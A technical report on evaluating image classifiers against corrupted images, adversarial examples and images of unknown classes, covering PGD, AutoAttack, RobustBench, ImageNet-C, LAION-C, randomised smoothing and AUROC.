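# Evaluating classifiers on clean, corrupted, adversarial and out-of-distribution test data

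## The kinds of test data and the right answer to each

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on images that people have labelled. They then judge it by its accuracy on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. The test set normally comes from the same source as the training images. In use, a classifier also receives blurred or foggy images, images that someone has altered to cause a mistake, and images of things not on its list. Researchers have built separate tests for each of these, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

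### From scores to a label

Take a classifier with two classes, phone and radio. For each image, the last layer of the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the confidence. With two classes, both depend only on the gap between the logits. Equal logits give each class 50%, a lead of 2 gives the leading class 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%.

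In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned against reading softmax confidence as the chance that the answer is right, because the exponential in softmax grows so fast. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs than on right answers, so it can help sort inputs even when it misstates the chance of being right.

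The softmax outputs cover only the known classes, so the two-class network still divides 100% of the probability between phone and radio when given an image of a teapot. The simplest way to let a classifier decline to label an input is to set a threshold and reject any input whose confidence falls below it.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the source of image–label pairs $(x,y)$ and $f(x)$ the classifier's label for $x$. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) write in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that most tests measure $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$, the chance of a right label on a fresh draw from $\mathcal{D}$. Test accuracy estimates this probability. With 10,000 independent test images and 95% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate applies only to $\mathcal{D}$,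 so more test images from the same source would make it more precise but give no information about accuracy on foggy images.

### Five kinds of test data

*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) sorts test inputs into five kinds, using a phone as the example. *Neural Networks* published the peer-reviewed version (Spratling, 2025). The table adapts the phone example.

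| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | A new photograph of a phone, from the same source as the training photographs | Label: phone |
| Corrupted data | The same photograph after a fixed procedure has added blur, noise or fog | Label: phone |
| Adversarial example | The same photograph after a search has found tiny pixel changes that turn the answer into "radio" | Label: phone |
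| Novel-class image | A pocket calculator, when training included no calculators | Rejection |
| Unrecognisable image | A photograph with its pixels in random order | Rejection |

The first three rows show members of known classes. A person would still see a phone in them, so the label should not change. The last two rows show members of unknown classes, so every label on the list is wrong.

The demand to accept unusual examples of known classes conflicts with the demand to reject unknown classes. A phone photographed from an unusual angle, or with a smashed screen, may look less like the training photographs than a calculator does, yet the classifier should accept the phone and reject the calculator. The right answer also depends on the task. Spratling notes that a defect-detection system should flag the smashed screen, while a classifier should label the image "phone".

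There is some dispute about rejection in the first three rows. Some measures for adversarial defences count the rejection of an altered image as a success. Spratling objects that a classifier could then score well by rejecting many images that nobody can tell from the originals. But a clean image can be ambiguous, like a badly handwritten letter, and it is sensible to reject it in that case. Spratling's own measure, the detection accuracy rate, counts a rejection as a success whenever the label would have been wrong. The table gives the ideal response, and rejection is the next best response when the classifier would otherwise mislabel the image.

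### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Much of the literature calls some or all unusual inputs "out-of-distribution", which can mean either that the inputs look different but belong to the same classes, or that they belong to new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls these covariate shift and semantic shift, and treats them as independent axes. Covariate shift occurs when a vision system works at night, where its performance may drop even though the objects are familiar. An example of semantic shift is a system encountering a bicycle when it was never trained on that class.

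*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining "out-of-distribution detection", and their experiments cover both meanings of the term. They tested a digit classifier on letters and other characters, which are new classes. They also trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and treated product reviews as out-of-distribution, although product reviews are also positive or negative.

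Usage of "out-of-distribution" has not settled since. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus on how to treat images with changed appearance. Existing tests either left them out or treated them as images to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detection methods, reserves the term for new classes, because a blurry dog is still a dog. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST, in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, instead defines out-of-distribution data as data collected at a different time and possibly under different conditions, and does not mention new classes.

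This affects scores as well as vocabulary. If a detector flags the blurry dog, one test records a success and another records an error.

Spratling also argues that the right response to a test image depends on whether its class is known, not on its distance from the training images. Two photographs of one object from different sides may share almost no pixel values and still be easy to classify. An adversarial example is hard to classify even though it is nearly identical to its original.

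The terms in this report follow that view. *Distribution shift* means a change in what the inputs look like while the set of classes stays the same. An *unknown class* is one absent from training, and its members are either novel-class or unrecognisable images. The report uses "out-of-distribution" on its own only in titles and when describing other people's usage.

### Threat models and adversarial training

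An attacker with complete freedom could replace the phone photograph with one of a radio, and "radio" would then be the right answer. So any claim about adversarial examples needs a *threat model*, a rule that fixes what the attacker may do. Without one, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue, claims for a defence are often impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. They divide a threat model into three parts:

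- The goal may be any wrong label, or one particular wrong label.
- The knowledge ranges from full access to the network (white-box) to the ability to submit inputs and read the answers (black-box). Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- The capability, for images, is usually a distance measure and a maximum size $\varepsilon$, so that the altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$.

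Two distance measures are common. Under $\ell_\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For the 32-by-32 colour images in the CIFAR-10 data set, Spratling uses the usual $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Under $\ell_2$, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limit of 0.5 lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 steps each, or a single value by about 127 steps.

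The test only makes sense if the changes to the image are small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change every pixel's value by more than half its range can turn any image plain grey.

Carlini and colleagues concede that these distance limits match real threats poorly. In malware detection, for instance, the altered program must still work as malware, and the number of changed bytes may not matter. Robustness within the limits does not guarantee safety, but they defend the limits as a minimum test because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

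Corrupted data gives an average over a set of changes. An adversarial test looks for the worst case, and robust accuracy is

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

An image counts as an error if even one $\delta$ succeeds. Random trials are a poor substitute for searching for such a $\delta$. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. But a search can also miss a successful $\delta$, so the robust accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper limit on the true value.

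*Adversarial training* puts the search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the right class gets a low softmax output. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice each step searches for a damaging change to the current images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their true labels. The next step needs fresh examples, because the weights have moved. A network trained without adversarial examples is a *standard model*.

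### What each kind of data can reveal about the decision boundary

Spratling argues for using all five kinds of test data by treating each image as a point in a space of features. Each known class occupies a region of that space, and the classifier's boundaries determine which label each point gets. Clean images sample the inside of the known regions, while corrupted images sample larger or different parts of them. Adversarial examples test the borders between known classes. Novel-class and unrecognisable images fall outside all the known regions.

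For example, suppose phones occupy a disc of radius 1 in the plane around $(-2, 0)$, and radios a disc of radius 1 around $(2, 0)$. Clean test images lie within 0.5 of their class's centre, and corrupted ones within 0.8. The classifier uses only the horizontal coordinate $h$, with a logit of $-h$ for phone and $h$ for radio. Its boundary is therefore the vertical line $h = 0$, and it labels everything to the left a phone and everything to the right a radio.

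This classifier scores 100% on both clean and corrupted data. It also assigns every other point in the plane to one of the two classes. It classifies a calculator at $(-2, 5)$, well outside the phone disc, as a phone with 98% confidence, the same confidence it gives a phone at the centre of the disc. It classifies scrambled pixels at $(-10, -20)$ as a phone with more than 99.9999% confidence.

A rejection threshold hardly helps. A threshold of 90% accepts all the clean and corrupted test images, but it rejects only a strip down the middle, where $h$ lies between about $-1.1$ and $1.1$, so it also accepts the calculator and the scrambled pixels.

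Adversarial examples reveal a different mistake. If the line moves to $h = -1.1$, it cuts off the edge of the phone disc. No clean or corrupted test image lies in the part cut off, so both scores stay perfect. But an attacker who may move a point by 0.2 can push a corrupted phone from $(-1.2, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$, which is still in the phone disc, and the classifier will answer "radio". Mądry and colleagues draw a similar picture, in which a straight line separates the data points but cuts through the squares of permitted changes around them. If the line moves back to $h = 0$, the same attack fails everywhere, so the classifier passes the adversarial test too. Only inputs from unknown classes would reveal that it has no outer boundary.

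Real networks draw far more complicated boundaries than one line, but their confidence also rises with distance. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical linear parts in that region, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit in almost every direction, and the confidence approaches 100%.

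The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also show that it does not hold for radial basis function networks, whose scores shrink with distance from the training points. Far from those points, these networks assign the classes nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably constructed extra class also prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

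The geometric argument shows that a classifier can do well on some kinds of data and badly on others. Experiments are needed to find out how often real classifiers do this. Even testing on all five kinds does not determine where the boundaries lie, because every test set is finite, and Spratling calls the benchmark's own selection small and arbitrary.

### Which combinations earlier studies tested

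According to Spratling, most work in the field has historically looked only at clean data. Research on adversarial examples usually reports clean accuracy as well. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, also includes corrupted data but ranks models on one kind of data at a time. Work on rejecting unknown classes mostly leaves out how well models label known ones. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of both attacks and unknown classes, likewise found that the vast majority of studies address only one of the two.

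A minority of studies combined more kinds of data. Several used clean, corrupted and adversarial data but left out unknown classes. Others used clean data and unknown classes with either corrupted or adversarial data. Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) covered all four kinds, but trained their networks slightly differently for each test, so they tested no single network on all four. Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2024) tested models on corrupted, adversarial and unknown-class images in a common benchmark, but measured only whether a model detected the change in its inputs, not whether it labelled the known classes correctly. The nearest predecessor to Spratling's benchmark, by Zhu and colleagues (2024), scored labels and rejections together on clean, corrupted and novel-class images. It left out adversarial examples and unrecognisable images, the two kinds on which the networks in Spratling's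 tests almost always did worst.

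## Tests with corrupted and adversarial images

If a classifier correctly labels 74 of 75 distorted versions of a photograph, it scores 74/75, or 98.7%, for that photograph in a corruption test. In an adversarial test it scores zero, because a photograph counts as correct only if no permitted change causes a mistake. Researchers can reuse the original labels in both tests, but only the corruption test gives every classifier the same altered images.

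### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The best-known corruption test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over a set $C$ of corruption functions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each type has five levels of severity, so each validation image has 75 altered versions.

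| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Raw error rates on these corruptions are hard to compare, because fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

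$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

As an invented example, suppose a newer network's error rates on fog at five severities are 35, 50, 65, 80 and 90%, and AlexNet's are 60, 72, 82, 91 and 95%. The sums are 320 and 400, so the newer network's corruption error is 80%. Suppose also that its clean error is 24% and AlexNet's is 44%, close to the real gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Fog then adds $320 - 5\times 24 = 200$ points of error to the newer network and $400 - 5\times 44 = 180$ to AlexNet. The relative corruption error is the ratio of these increases, 111%. The newer network has a lower error rate at every severity, but fog increases its error more than AlexNet's.

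Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. The mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but clean error also fell, from 43.5% to 23.9%. Many of the later networks had a worse relative mCE than AlexNet. They concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement, and that robustness to corruption in itself had barely changed.

Under their protocol, researchers should avoid training on the test corruptions and should report it if they do. The goal was to measure how networks handle new distortions, and earlier work had shown that training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

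### How a corruption test ages

That protocol is hard to follow when the training set is a large part of the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar distortions. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of images scraped from web pages, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. If a model trained on such a collection scores well on ImageNet-C, the score doesn't show whether it has learned to handle new distortions or has already seen these ones.

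Their replacement, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions that rarely occur even on the web, again at five levels. It uses 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, which gives about 131,000 distorted images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024.

They also tested people. Each of 19 students saw 600 images in a dark laboratory, 2.5 seconds per image, and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels.

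| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with a small picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
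| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. People still did better than models on Mosaic, but only very slightly better on Glitched. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on this kind of test.

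People might have scored higher with more viewing time, and each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines results from different individuals. Some of the models' lead probably comes from the background. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues think the models used what remained visible around it. Models and people also often failed on different images. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance, their agreement stayed below about 0.45. The models' higher accuracy on these distortions therefore probably doesn't come from processing images the way people do.

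It is also difficult to prove that a distortion is new to a model. Li and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. Models score lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, and LAION-C is further from the web images (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40) on a standard measure of distance between image collections, which uses features extracted by a neural network. Low accuracy is the weaker evidence, because a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the information in the image. To check this, Li and colleagues trained one model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical lines, so much of the information had survived. These gains also show how easily LAION-C would become outdated if developers trained on it.

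### Severity and human difficulty

An average over five severities can hide the fact that the better model at one severity is worse at another. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used more than 20 methods to train networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, then picked the networks that did best at level 4. Among small networks, those trained with CAD scored 94.1% at that level and those trained with Mixup scored 93.2%. At level 5, the CAD networks scored 78.7% and the Mixup networks 84.1%. At level 6, the scores were 58.6% and 69.2%.

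Larger networks reduced such gaps but did not remove them, and the same pattern appeared on small colour photographs with simulated low light. Both tasks are much simpler than ImageNet, so the reversals may differ in size there, but they still show that a lead at one severity is weak evidence of a lead at the next. The experiments also included CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions. After being adapted to a new task, CLIP sometimes lost far more accuracy under a mild but unfamiliar distortion than networks trained from scratch did. This is consistent with the suspicion that web-scale training helps mainly with distortions that occur on the web.

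A further problem is that severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of blur share a number and little else. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, place distortions on one scale according to how much they hurt human accuracy. They convert accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and compute

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the mean log-odds on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. If people average log-odds of 3 (95% accuracy) on undistorted images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and log-odds of 1 (73%) on blurred ones, the blur scores $(1-3)/0.5 = -4$.

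Xu and colleagues used a statistical clustering method on existing human data to sort 65 combinations of distortion and level into four difficulty groups, from close to undistorted up to extreme. People did no better than guessing in the extreme group, so it is doubtful that those images still have a right answer. Human errors also depended more on the difficulty group than on the type of distortion.

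Xu and colleagues object to dividing by AlexNet's errors because the resulting scores depend on one network's peculiarities. Their own scale is arguably more meaningful, although it is based on only four people per combination. However, it does not measure how difficult the images are for models. On LAION-C's luminance checkerboard, the best person scored 63.4% and the best model 98.6%.

### Projected gradient descent

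An adversarial test needs a way to search for damaging changes. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues also use inside adversarial training. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ it works as follows:

1. Start from a random image within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.
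3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set by resetting any value that has gone beyond the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

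where $\Pi$ is the projection. Take a pixel with an original value of 100, a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If it starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105 and 107. The next step would reach 109, so the projection puts it at 108. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole change when its total length is too great.

The fast gradient sign method needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues tried both attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

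Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses. The conjecture was reasonable for their own networks, but PGD was less effective against later defences.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which someone has to choose and which can be wrong for a particular network. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p_y$ for the right class $y$. Its gradient is

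$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the phone logit leads the radio logit by 4, which gives a confidence of 98%. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 leaves every label the same but increases the lead to 4,000. The computer then rounds the two probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in, even though the network is no more robust than before.

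Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid such failures without any tuning for the particular network. It combines four attacks:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and restarts from the best point found so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss.
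- The second uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. It divides the gap between the right class's logit and its strongest rival's by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all logits by 1,000 has no effect. AutoAttack runs a version of it aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, called FAB, searches for the smallest change that turns the image into a given wrong class. It too tries nine classes.
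- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, based only on the network's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Variety matters because an attack that works well on one network can fail badly on another. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Another network had 79.28% accuracy both on clean images and under FAB, but 20.44% under Square Attack.

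### Why a failed attack proves little

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a damaging change. Adding attacks can only lower the bound. Computing robust accuracy exactly is usually infeasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that for the usual distance limits the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known.

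In the late 2010s, many researchers published loose bounds on robustness as if they were measurements. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens: a processing step may have no usable gradient, random elements may make the gradient noisy, or a long chain of computations may make it vanish or explode. In each case, there can still be changes to an image that fool the classifier, and an attacker can often find them by replacing or averaging the gradients.

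Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, but this helped less than they had hoped. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the defences' developers had tried to test them adaptively. In the same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

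The number of attack steps alone can change the conclusion. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks and measured the share of correctly labelled images that were still labelled correctly under attack. For ViT-B/16, the share fell from 60.1% under ten steps of PGD to 8.4% under 200, while for DINO ViT-S/16 it fell by only 2 percentage points. Across all 42 networks, the share under ten steps had essentially no correlation with the size of the later drop (rank correlation −0.006).

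The long attacks took 41 hours of processor time and the short ones took 2, so Huang and colleagues used the short attack to choose which networks to test with the long one. For each image, they measured how much further the ten-step attack got than a single step, relative to what the gradient at the original image predicts. A large difference suggests that the loss curves away from a straight line and that a longer search will find more adversarial images. The median of this measure ranked the networks well by how much accuracy they later lost, with a correlation of 0.81. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. When the researchers used the measure to choose 11 networks for the longer attack, all 11 were among those seventeen, compared with only five when they chose by survival rate. The measure helps to decide where to search harder, but the accuracy found under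 attack is still an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

### How RobustBench standardises the test

RobustBench tests every model with the same attack, AutoAttack, and the same limits. Its maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on developers' results. CIFAR-10 has one ranking for each of its two usual limits. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, has only an $\ell_\infty$ ranking, with the same limit as CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has one with a limit of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the four rankings held 186 entries in mid-2026 and that AutoAttack was still the standard test. RobustBench also has a separate ranking for corrupted images, which uses accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's errors.

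Croce and colleagues' ranking excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random elements, and models that run an optimisation loop before answering. These features often defeat standard attacks without adding much real robustness. Excluding such models makes the scores more reliable, but the ranking may also miss a good defence that has one of these features. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they would lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests became available.

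AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy even for permitted models. For the network on which FAB failed, the developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. Square Attack did much better than the gradient-based attacks despite using less information about the network, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points.

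RobustBench also invites outsiders to attack the listed models and shows the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. This addresses an objection from Tramèr and colleagues, who argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) have since tried to automate them with a language-model agent. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. It used models from early 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since.

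A fixed limit creates the same difficulty as a fixed severity. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the limit around RobustBench's value and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking. They recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against the limit $\varepsilon$. To draw it, they search for the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier wrong, then plot the share of images for which that change is larger than $\varepsilon$. They also point out that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. Their combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under $\ell_2$ with fewer queries. They compare each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks, which is informative but depends on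 which attacks are in the pool.

### Certified robustness as a lower bound

Instead of searching for a damaging change, a certificate proves that none exists within a stated limit. The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound on robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

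All three must refer to the same classifier, test images and threat model.

A leading method is randomised smoothing. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, labels each copy with the original network, and returns the most common label. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The probability of each label therefore cannot change abruptly, however irregular the original network is. If the leading class has probability $p_A$ at the original image, then after any change of $\ell_2$ length $r$ its probability is at least

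$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 61%. The guarantee ends where this lower limit reaches 50%, at $r = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \approx 0.64$. *Position* (2025) gives a more general formula,

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

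which also uses the probability $p_B$ of the second most likely class. It gives the same result here if $p_B = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a small sample of noisy copies identifies the leading class and a much larger sample gives a conservative lower estimate of its probability. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, and each answer requires many runs of the network. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

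In good cases the two bounds nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for certification by another method. The certificate guaranteed 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack left 93.96%, which a stronger search might have lowered, so the true value for that test set lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. The gap is usually wider. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports a notable gap between the robustness that smoothing certifies and the robustness measured by attacks. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of RobustBench because they often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weak proof rather than a vulnerable network.

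### Distortions and attacks outside the test

The mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C gives 15 types of corruption equal weight. A delivery robot in a rainy city encounters them in very different proportions, and may also encounter distortions the benchmark leaves out, such as wet lenses and headlight glare. The mCE is useful for comparing models on the same varied set of distortions, but it does not predict the error rate in a particular place. A model with a good average may still fail every time a rare combination of fog and camera angle occurs.

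Adversarial tests do search for such cases, but only within the stated threat model. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out that real attackers also change their methods over time. They designed four new attacks on ImageNet models and found that the defences of the time, which had not been trained against these attacks, provided little robustness to them.

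A model that is robust under one $\ell_p$ distance may not be robust under another with a different $p$. Scionis and colleagues note that a model that resists small changes to every pixel may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, and RobustBench has no ranking for those. Similarly, a certificate proving robustness to every change up to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5 does not cover a photograph turned by a few degrees, because a small rotation can change the pixel values along every edge by much more than that.

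## Tests with classes the model never learned

To test whether a classifier can reject images of classes it never learned, researchers mix test images of the known classes with images from other data sets. They give every image a score that should be higher for known classes and measure how well the score separates the two groups. They cannot test rejection by counting correct labels, because an image of an unknown class, such as a calculator when the only labels are phone and radio, has no correct label.

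### Ranking known and unknown images

Suppose a classifier trained on phones and radios receives five images of those classes and five of calculators. The table ranks the ten images by score, which here is the classifier's confidence.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | phone | calculator | phone | radio | phone | calculator | calculator | radio | calculator | calculator |
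| Confidence (%) | 99 | 98 | 97 | 92 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 52 |

At any threshold, the true positive rate is the share of known images accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of unknown images accepted. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second for every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. The five known images and five calculators here form 25 pairs. The top phone outranks all five calculators, the next three known images outrank four each, and the last radio outranks two. The known image therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 76%. Random scores would give about 50%.

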